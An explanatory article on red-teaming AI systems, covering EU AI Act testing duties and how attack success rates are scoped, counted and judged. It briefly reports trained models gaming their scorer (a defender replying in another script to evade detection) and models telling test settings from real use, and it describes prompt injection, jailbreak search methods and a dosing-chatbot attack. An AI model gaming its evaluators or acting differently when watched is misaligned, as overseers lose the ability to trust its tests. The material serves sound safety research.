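# Red-teaming high-risk AI systems: automated, internal and independent testing, what each covers, and how findings change residual-risk estimates

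## Red-teaming, high-risk systems and residual risk

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that people can study and fix the failures. In artificial intelligence, this usually involves sending a model or product the inputs that a careless, unlucky or hostile user might send, and recording the outputs. Developers do it before and after release. Since August 2025, European Union law has required the makers of the most powerful AI models to do a form of it. The results help developers judge whether the risk that remains after all the fixes is low enough to put the product on the market, a judgement that makers of medical devices have long had to make.

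The term "red-teaming" comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s American planners, among them analysts at the RAND Corporation, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security later adopted the term for specialists who break into an organisation's networks at its request and report how they did it. From about 2022 the developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, began using the term more broadly. *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm CMS, describes teams that test which inputs make a model produce "malicious output", which it takes to include plagiarism and breaches of data protection law as well as harmful content. An AI system can fail in these ways without anyone breaking in, even when an authorised user types an ordinary question.

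### A small example

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot for questions about medicines. The target system is the whole product under test: the language model, the hospital's standing instructions to it, any filter on its answers and any drug database it can search. The attacker is the person or program that writes the test inputs. Here the attacker asks for a child's dose of a common painkiller without giving the child's weight, as a tired nurse might, and the chatbot replies with an adult dose. The judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether an output counts as a failure. The judge in this example is a pharmacist, who reads the reply and marks it as a failure.

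If the attacker makes 200 such attempts and the pharmacist marks 14 replies as failures, the attack success rate is 14/200, or 7 per cent. (The field uses the word "attack" even when the input is as innocent as this one.)

The 7 per cent is the success rate of the attacker's attempts, not an estimate of how often the system would fail on the ward. The attacker chose questions that were likely to go wrong, and real nurses may leave out the weight far more or far less often. The figure also depends on how often the judge errs and on the threat model, which is the testers' stated set of harms, users, attackers and conditions. Testing 200 questions about painkillers also provides no evidence about drug interactions or questions in Polish. Coverage is how much of the range of possible failures in real use an exercise examines, and an exercise can produce a very precise success rate even when its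 coverage is very low.

Red-teaming overlaps with benchmarking, penetration testing and auditing. A benchmark has fixed questions and fixed scoring, which makes it good for comparing systems but poor for following up surprises. A red-teamer who sees the chatbot make mistakes with children's doses can spend the rest of the day on that topic. Testers can also turn a fixed set of successful attacks into a benchmark. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a computer system with its owners' knowledge, and they succeed if they gain access they should not have. Such a test would not detect the chatbot's wrong dose. An auditor checks a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, often by reading records. Those records may include red-team results, but an auditor can finish the job without entering any hostile inputs.

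### Who chooses the tests and who controls the results

In automated red-teaming, a program generates the test inputs and usually judges the outputs too. People still set its targets, and whoever runs the program, whether the developer or someone else, holds the results. An internal red team consists of human testers whom the developer employs or directs, including freelance experts who work to the developer's brief. The developer decides what they examine and what happens to their findings, including whether to disclose them. An independent third-party red team decides what to test, how to judge the results and what to publish without the developer's control. Independence comes in degrees, since an outside team often needs the developer's permission to access the system.

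Social and ethical red-teaming is defined by its aim rather than by who or what runs the tests. It looks for harms to people, such as discriminatory or medically wrong outputs, whereas security red-teaming looks for breaches. It can be automated, internal or independent. For example, a program can send a hiring tool thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and the developer's own staff or outside researchers can try the same thing by hand.

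### Which systems count as high-risk

In ordinary speech, a high-risk AI system is one whose failure can seriously harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines the category with a list. A system can enter the list in two ways under *Article 6* (European Commission online edition).

One way for an AI system to count as high-risk is to be a product that certain EU safety laws regulate, or a safety component of such a product, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices are the main example for this subject. A chatbot that recommends doses would be high-risk on this basis if device law treats it as a device that needs outside assessment, while a chatbot that only gives visiting hours would not.

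A system can also qualify as high-risk because of its use. *Annex III*, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these uses, which include filtering job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness (fraud detection is exempt), pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients, along with various uses in education, policing, border control and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, hiring systems are included because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

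A system on the Annex III list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) makes this assessment itself and must document it.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what it is "intended" to do, a word that recurs throughout the list. A general chatbot that thousands of people ask about their medicines can fall outside the high-risk class if its maker never meant it for medical use. The Commission was supposed to explain how to classify such cases by 2 February 2026, but did not publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 19 May.

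### Risk and residual risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* inserts this definition wherever the word "risk" appears in the article. ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, defines risk the same way. It defines residual risk as the risk that remains after the manufacturer has put risk control measures in place.

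Suppose the hospital's supplier responds to the 14 failures by adding a filter that blocks any children's dose unless the nurse has entered a weight. The attacker tries again and now gets 2 failures in 200 attempts. That 1 per cent is the failure rate in the test, not the residual risk. A wrong answer harms a child only if the nurse believes it, nobody catches it and the child receives the dose, and the harm may then range from nausea to death. Red-teaming examines only whether the system gives a wrong answer. Estimating residual risk takes further data and some assumptions, which a later section works through.

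### Testing and acceptable risk under Article 9

The Act's main rule on these matters is *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system is used as intended. It must also estimate the risks that may emerge from that use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", add any risks found by monitoring after sale, and adopt measures in response. The provider must first change the design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that design cannot remove, and then give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training.

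The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who judges, but in practice the provider does so first. The European Parliament and Council note in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, that among the Annex III uses only biometric systems currently call for assessment by outside bodies. The provider of a hiring or credit tool therefore decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and answers to the authorities afterwards.

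The article is more definite about testing. Providers must test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The hospital's supplier might set a limit in advance of one dangerous answer per thousand dose questions. The word "prior" matters because a supplier that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always pass. But a red team's success rate can't be compared directly with such a threshold, because the threshold applies to questions as nurses ask them, while the red team chose its questions to provoke dangerous answers.

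Article 9 does not mention red-teaming or adversarial testing, so a provider could try to satisfy it by testing only a representative sample of ordinary cases. That seems hard to reconcile with the duty to estimate risks under foreseeable misuse, which is difficult unless somebody attempts the misuse. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which also suggests a need for tests beyond an average sample of users.

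Testing for discrimination is legally difficult because EU law specially protects data on people's ethnicity, health or religion. Under Article 4a, introduced by the 2026 amendments, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The article also extends this permission, on similar conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI systems.

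### Robustness under Article 15

*Article 15*, again in the European Commission's edition, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy level in the instructions for use. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them, as when the nurse forgets the weight. They must also resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the system behaves. The threats the article lists include tampering with training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

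Article 15 requires a provider's system to withstand attacks but does not prescribe a particular way to show that it can. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the parallel ones for general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendments, a system that meets the conditions of the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

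### Adversarial testing under Article 55

Elsewhere, the Act expressly requires a different group of companies to attack their own systems. They are providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products, but the duty covers only models "with systemic risk". CMS explains that the Act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities behind that label if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Their technical documentation must describe, where applicable, any "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", wording that testing by an internal team is enough to satisfy.

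The duty is meant to find systemic risks, meaning harms that stem from the most powerful capabilities and can spread at scale. It was not written for errors such as a wrong dose on one ward. If the hospital's chatbot runs on such a model, the model's developer will have tested it for large-scale dangers, without the hospital's instructions, filter or drug database. The chatbot's supplier is responsible for the rest. To connect the two parties, the Act requires a written agreement in which a model's supplier specifies the information and technical access that the maker of the high-risk system needs.

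Even careful testing of the model may reveal less than it once did. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

CMS warns that if a red team records a harmful output and that output later injures someone, the developer's knowledge of it may help to make the product "defective" under EU product liability law. Claimants may also ask to see the records. These risks could tempt a firm to write little down, but Article 55 does not allow that for models with systemic risk.

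### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, the adversarial-testing duty is in force, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply. The original Act would have applied Articles 9 and 15 to Annex III uses from August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments postponed this because technical standards and national authorities were late. Older general-purpose models have a separate grace period, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms.

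| Duty | Applies to | From |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 9 and 15 | Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (before the amendment: 2 August 2026) |
| Articles 9 and 15 | Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (before the amendment: 2 August 2027) |
| Article 55 | Models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55 | The same, if on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |

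Systems already on sale when the high-risk duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool whose first copy reaches the market in November 2027 can stay on sale unchanged, with no Article 9 assessment of its residual risk. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For chatbots, the exemption will depend largely on whether a new version of the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

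The amendments also allow the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety law already protects people equally well, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Depending on what it decides, makers of AI medical devices may do some of their risk management under device law instead of Article 9.

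## How an exercise is scoped and scored

The AI Act requires some developers to attack their own systems but leaves the design of the attacks almost entirely to them. Before writing any test inputs, the team sets a threat model, which specifies which harms to look for, whose behaviour to imitate, what the attacker can see and change, how long the work will last, and whether to test the bare model or the whole product. The meaning of the final success rate depends on the threat model and on how the team counts successes. The same system can score 5 per cent or 40 per cent depending on the counting method.

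### Writing the threat model

Microsoft's red team describes a threat model with five parts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025): the system under test, the actor, the tactic, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. In its example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's emails, and the actor is a scammer who hides instructions for the assistant in an email to the user. This tactic, called prompt injection, works because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the data they are processing. The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, like the nurse who forgets to give the child's weight, and Microsoft's testers play that role too.

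When OpenAI chooses which harms to test for, it considers where it expects the new model to be more capable, where earlier models broke its content policies, and how people are likely to use the system. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company also decides who will test, which versions they will get, and what form their reports will take. Testers given an early version may report failures that the finished product's filters would stop, and they can't find failures that those filters introduce.

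*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red-teaming as a branch of the older practice in computer security and criticises AI teams for doing little of this planning. The common faults it lists include ignoring easier routes to the same harm and imagining attackers without evidence that they exist. It recommends making the threat model as specific as possible, with attacker profiles drawn from real intelligence and usage records. That advice is easier to follow for fraud and theft, which leave plenty of records, than for a harm that nobody has yet caused.

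An attacker's access to the model limits what they can try. A person at a chat window types one message at a time and sees only the replies. A programming interface lets software send thousands of inputs. Someone with access to the model's internals can also inspect its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The attacker in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) works through the programming interface and sees only the text that comes back.

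*GPT-Red* (2026) describes the more unusual mix of powers that OpenAI gives its automated attacker, GPT-Red. The attacker can alter one search result, or a few unimportant files, that the target system will read during a task, but it cannot edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions. It gets a limited number of queries. However, it sometimes sees a full record of what the target did, and often the probabilities that the model assigned to each piece of text, which is more than most real outsiders would see. A low success rate under these rules suggests that the target can resist outsiders who plant one malicious web page, but it is no evidence that the target can resist an employee who can edit the standing instructions.

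Time limits vary just as widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports human exercises lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks, while PAIR, an automated method, stops after 20 queries. A system that withstands 20 queries may still fail against a determined person with two weeks to work.

The last choice is whether to test the bare model or the whole product. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues for testing whole systems because real adversaries attack whole systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) regards the two as complementary, because weaknesses in the model affect how the product should be built, and knowledge of the product shows which weaknesses deserve attention. In the hospital example, testing only the bare model would miss an outdated dose in the drug database, while testing only the product could miss a model weakness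 that the filter hides until the supplier changes the filter.

### How the instructions change the findings

Even with a fixed threat model, the wording of the testers' instructions can affect what they find. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 on exercises with human testers and 190 on automated methods, and identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions differ. These include length, how narrowly the instructions name the harm, whether they define it, whether they give examples, and how much time and expertise they call for. Anthropic once told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers have supplied categories of harm with criteria for each. Instructions for people often limit what they may do, but instructions for programs commonly say to disregard ethical limits, because the attacking model might otherwise refuse the task.

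The researchers then ran an experiment in which only the instructions varied. They took five real briefs, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to the mind) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For autonomy, the broad version named the general harm, the intermediate version named loss of intellectual property, and the specific version added the example of reproducing a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*.

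The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with PAIR. The researchers aimed the attacks at five target models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts produced valid results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
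| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Success dipped slightly at the intermediate level of detail, but the pattern varied by type of harm. For harms to autonomy and to the body, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7 per cent. One of the larger effects was on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets. Broad instructions about physical harm succeeded in 13.9 per cent of attempts against it, but naming loss of life cut that to about 5 per cent. Feffer and colleagues think that explicit mention of grave harms triggered refusals that vaguer requests avoided.

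The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers set the level of detail, but the other properties came with the briefs. Only the Anthropic and UK briefs contain examples, and only the Meta and UK briefs define the harms. Each comparison is therefore between two briefs and three others, which also differ in many other ways. When the researchers replaced the attacker with a frontier model (one of the most capable available), neither examples nor definitions had a statistically significant effect until the term for differences between briefs was removed from the analysis. Length was the strongest predictor in the main experiment, but it had no significant effect when the target was a frontier model alone.

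Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate is "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind it, which is a little strong given that the differences are mostly a few percentage points and the four properties together explain about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes in their statistical model. Still, the rate with examples is one and a half times the rate without them, easily enough to reverse a ranking of two systems whose testers had different instructions. The choice of harm also mattered almost as much as the choice of target model, with a typical change of harm multiplying the odds of success by 1.24 and a typical change of model multiplying them by 1.31.

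All the attackers in this experiment were simulated. The briefs were written for people, and a model that follows its instructions literally may react to a definition or an example quite differently from a security specialist with ten years' experience. The study includes no comparable experiment with human testers and states that simulations can't replace one.

### What an attack success rate estimates

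A success rate describes the results of one set of attempts, but people usually want it to show more, for example that one system is safer than another or that a fix worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws an analogy with a clinical trial. If 65 per cent of patients on a new drug survive three years and 40 per cent on the old one do, doctors care about those figures mainly as estimates for patients outside the trial. A success rate is likewise an estimate of some underlying probability, and the testers need to specify which one.

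Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, specify it with a threat model of three components:

- The success criteria are the ideal rule for deciding whether a reply is a failure. The judge only approximates this rule.
- The goal distribution is the range of harmful things an attacker might want, with how often each occurs. The list of test prompts is meant to be a sample from it.
- The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints.

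The exercise should estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, as judged by the ideal rule, for a goal drawn from that distribution under those conditions. Changing the rule, the distribution or the conditions changes the quantity being estimated, even if reports still call it the "attack success rate".

One of the paper's two requirements for a meaningful comparison of success rates is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Red-teaming studies make comparisons similar to judging a drug by setting its two-year survival rate against a rival's three-year rate. The Fable study tested Fable 5 with one attacking model and Fable 5.1, some months later, with a newer attacker. It acknowledges that the two rates compare pairs of attacker and target, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the target alone.

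Measurement validity, the second requirement, means that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. A poor sample of goals can undermine it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a list of 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study that had reported success rates above 80 per cent for political activities on two OpenAI models. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category; seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something forbidden rather than asking it to do so, and a model that answered politely was scored as unsafe.

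The two requirements matter when someone turns the findings into a rate and compares it with another rate. They don't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples, because a single reply recommending a fatal dose proves that the system can produce one, whatever the goal distribution.

### Counting repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one another time. Suppose the hospital's chatbot has a 5 per cent chance of giving a dangerous answer to any test question, independently each time. A team that asks each question once will report a rate of about 5 per cent. A team that asks each question ten times and counts a success if at least one answer is dangerous will report about 40 per cent for the same chatbot, because the probability that all ten answers are safe is 0.95^10, or about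 0.60.

A third team might count a success only if all ten attempts work. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes this kind of rule for measuring how reliably an attack works. Under this rule, the attack's success rate against the chatbot would be about one in ten trillion.

The threat model decides which rule fits. Someone trying to extract forbidden material can try again until it works, so one success in ten is what counts. A nurse normally asks once and acts on the answer, which makes the single-attempt rate the relevant one for the ward. (Many nurses asking similar questions will add up to many attempts, but then the useful figure is the expected number of dangerous answers.)

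The probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the probability of success on one attempt. Applying this formula to a whole set of questions assumes that every question has the same p. If 5 per cent of the questions always produce a dangerous answer and the rest never do, the single-attempt rate is again 5 per cent, but ten attempts per question also give only 5 per cent. If half the questions produce a dangerous answer 10 per cent of the time and the other half never do, the single-attempt rate is still 5 per cent, but ten attempts give about 33 per cent. The average single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to predict the result of many attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead gives each question its own probability of success, estimates the distribution of those probabilities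 from a small number of attempts per question, and uses it to predict the rate for a larger number.

Scoring competing methods by different rules has produced misleading results in published work. One study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues reported an 89 per cent success rate for its own jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's refusals) and 31 per cent for a rival. It took one reply per prompt for the rival, but for its own method it generated 392, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one and checked whether that one succeeded. With 392 attempts, even a prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once.

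Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that study on two older Llama 2 chat models. The original study attributed its results to particular settings for how randomly the model picks its words. In the rerun, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20 per cent under most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness made some prompts less likely to succeed, but it also gave many otherwise hopeless prompts a small chance of success, which becomes fairly large over 49 attempts.

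Chouldechova and colleagues also gave one of these models each of the 160 prompts from the other study 50 times, with a high randomness setting and no jailbreak. For 83 per cent of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a slightly different judge. They therefore ask anyone reporting a best-of-many score for a new jailbreak to show that it beats repeating the plain prompt.

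### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss a real failure or flag a harmless reply. When real failures are rare, false flags distort the score more than misses do, because most replies are harmless.

Suppose the chatbot gives 2,000 replies, of which 20 (1 per cent) are dangerous. The judge, now a language model, flags 90 per cent of dangerous replies and 5 per cent of harmless ones. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 dangerous replies and 99 of the 1,980 harmless ones. The reported failure rate is 117/2,000, or 5.9 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the flagged replies are real failures. If the supplier then halves the number of dangerous replies, the reported rate falls only to 5.4 per cent, which hides most of the improvement.

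Statisticians have had a remedy for this since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. In the terms used here:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the chatbot, the formula gives (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 1 per cent, which is the correct rate. The correction needs both of the judge's rates, so people have to label a sample of replies that the judge has also scored. When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate were 4 per cent, the same 5.85 per cent would imply a true failure rate of about 2 per cent, and if it were 6 per cent, the formula would give a negative number. Estimating the false-positive rate to within one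 percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless replies that people have labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, roughly 200 labelled items narrow the answer to a range ten percentage points wide, too wide to be useful here. A later section covers how to put bounds on such estimates.

The correction also fails if the judge makes errors at different rates on the labelled sample and in the test. This is a particular problem when comparing systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each. The reported failure rates are 46 and 60 per cent, because the judge misses more failures in one system and raises more false alarms about the other. They also cite a study in which a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24 per cent against Claude Haiku.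 A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 36 per cent for Sonnet and 64 per cent for Haiku.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels, using replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four common judges did on average only slightly better than chance. To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that another automated judge had flagged, and people rated 1,437 of these, or 22 per cent, as harmful. The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that make up most replies and are easy to score. The study is strong evidence that an automated judge's flag is a poor sign of harm when a model is under attack, but it doesn't show that such judges are useless on ordinary replies.

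Repeated attempts make it more likely that a request will produce at least one false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, ten attempts per request will produce at least one flagged reply for about 40 per cent of requests, even if the system never fails. In the study, the attack that relied most on repetition made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before concluding that the system has failed.

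Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong by the human labels, which suggests that they share blind spots. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, illustrates one such blind spot. A manual check of 500 of its judge's decisions found 43 false positives and 3 missed failures. In all 43 false positives, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate, but the judge had reacted to the topic.

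Human labels also have limits. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model was willing to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. That would be the wrong criterion for the hospital, since a wrong dose usually comes in a reply meant to help. Judging the dose takes clinicians, who may disagree. Labellers should also read some of the replies that the judge passed as safe, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal the failures it missed.

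## Automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, programs can both write the attacks and judge the results. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that writes, sends and scores about 120 test inputs a minute. That volume doesn't guarantee coverage, because all 120 could be rewordings of one question.

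### The search loop

Most automated attackers run a version of the same loop. It starts from a seed harm, a short description of something the target system should never do. An attacking model proposes an input, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacking model revises its input based on the score.

```
for each seed harm:
    history = empty
    repeat up to K times:
        input = attacker(seed harm, history)
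        reply = target(input)
        score = judge(seed harm, reply)
        add (input, reply, score) to history
        if score > threshold:
            record a failure and stop
    if nothing succeeded:
        record "no failure in K attempts"
```

For the hospital's chatbot, the seed harm might be "recommends an overdose for a child". The attacking model first asks for a dose without giving the child's weight. The chatbot asks for the weight, and the judge scores that safe reply 0.1 out of 1. On the next attempt, the attacking model gives the weight in pounds without the unit. The chatbot reads the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. The judge scores this 0.95 and the loop stops.

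In some versions of automated red-teaming, every attempt opens a new conversation, so the target has no record of earlier attempts. In others, the attempts form one long conversation, so the attacker can build on what the target has already said. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the second design, with a success threshold of 0.9. It scores each turn separately so that training can reward the message that worked. An earlier method wrote all its messages before seeing any replies.

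Because the loop stops at the first success, it doesn't measure how often the failure would recur. If it ends without a success, the only finding is that this attacker failed within this budget.

### Families of attacker

| Family | What it searches | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe library | Nothing; it replays stored inputs | Replies only |
| Iterative refinement | Wordings of one request at a time | Replies only |
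| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Settings of the attacking model itself | Very many replies during training, few afterwards |
| Gradient search | Individual pieces of text in the input | The model's weights |
| Variety-seeking search | A whole set of dissimilar inputs | Replies only |

Garak, an open-source tool that Nvidia maintains, is a fixed probe library. Each probe tries to elicit one kind of failure, and a matching detector checks the replies for it. Anyone can rerun the same probes on a new version of a model to check whether old faults have come back, but Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues warn in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) that developers may over-optimise their models for a fixed set. The probes also have to suit the product. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari note in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies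 for Assurance and Security* (2026) that a banking chatbot's success rate can mislead if the probes have nothing to do with banking.

Iterative refinement uses the loop above with an ordinary language model as the attacker. PAIR works this way, and so does Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which tries several revisions at each step and drops the unpromising ones. Both need only the target's replies, so outsiders can use them on commercial products.

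Gradient search calculates how small changes to the input would shift the probability of a forbidden answer and keeps the changes that raise it. This requires the target's weights, so in practice outsiders can use it only on open models. It often produces strings that no person would type. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, says such strings have little diagnostic use for safety teams and transfer poorly to closed models. However, Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which they did transfer.

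Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself by rewarding it for inputs that succeed. Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia wanted an attacker that could pursue goals it had never trained on. A large model wrote examples of each goal, ways of disguising the request, and a scoring guide for the judge. The attacker, a small model (Qwen3-8B), earned a low reward for garbled output, slightly more for a well-formed attack that failed, and a high reward for one that succeeded. After training, it did better than the untrained model on the goals held back from training. The researchers measured this with garak's detectors, which weren't used in training, so the improvement can't come merely from learning to fool the training judge.

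Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained an attacker model and a defender model in alternation, and had to add rules to stop both from gaming the scoring. The attacker sometimes answered the harmful question itself instead of writing a message that would get the defender to answer it. The defender could have avoided detection by the scorer by replying to English requests in another script. The rules now give both behaviours a score of zero. The study also found that removing a model's refusal training did not automatically make it a good attacker.

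### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker that earns rewards only for success tends to settle on whatever works first. The arithmetic of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method in both the Nvidia and the Microsoft study, shows how this happens. For each seed harm the attacking model writes a group of inputs. In the simplest version, each input gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training then computes its advantage:

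advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of inputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of inputs with a negative one. Suppose that in a group of 16 inputs, four present the request as fiction and three of these succeed. Two ask for a translation, and one succeeds. The other ten all fail. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The advantages sum to about 4.6 for fiction and 1.2 for translation, so training favors fiction more strongly.

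The next group therefore contains more fiction. Once fiction dominates, the mean reward approaches 0.75, so translation falls below average even though it still works half the time. Training then makes translation rarer, and a real weakness drops out of the search. If every input in the group eventually succeeds, all the advantages are zero and training no longer pushes the attacker to try anything else.

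Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs that rewarded the attacker only for success. By the end, the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original target for 58 to 85 per cent of the test harms, up from 4 per cent or less. The variety of the inputs it wrote for each harm fell by 37 to 39 per cent, measured as the average distance between inputs after converting each to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Part of that fall occurred because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to be closer together on this measure. Among texts of similar length, the fall was about 30 per cent.

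The three runs did not all narrow in the same way. In one, 79 per cent of successful attacks ended up presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical, while in another 32 per cent did. The experiment used 26 harms, single messages and two open models. It had no comparison run with a different reward, so it can't show what caused the narrowing. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw variety collapse even though they also rewarded the quality of the attacker's messages, which suggests that rewarding more qualities doesn't help unless variety is one of them. Two recent techniques for preserving randomness during GRPO training did not solve the problem either.

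One remedy is to add a diversity term to the reward, so that an attack scores higher if it differs from earlier ones. Tava cites several methods of this kind. Their weak point is the measure of difference, because an attacker can get the bonus by rewording an old trick until it looks new. If the bonus is too large, it also rewards strange inputs that don't work.

Another remedy is an archive that stores different types of attack separately. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents Rainbow Teaming as the first method to apply this idea to attacks on language models. Mitra's version uses a grid with three dimensions (type of approach, text encoding and text length), each with six values, which gives 216 cells. Each cell keeps its best-scoring attempt, so a very successful attempt can't displace a weaker one of another type. The program picks attempts from the archive, alters them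 and tries again.

Mitra's search filled 36 of the 216 cells. The first attempt to land in an empty cell fills it even if the target refuses, so a filled cell isn't necessarily a failure. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no stored attempt got a compliant answer. The judge checked only for refusal phrases and was wrong on about 12 per cent of a small sample, so some of the grid may be mislabelled.

A grid-based search also finds variety only along the dimensions its designers chose. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) instead groups attacks with similar text into "species". The program uses these groups to determine which attacks to combine.

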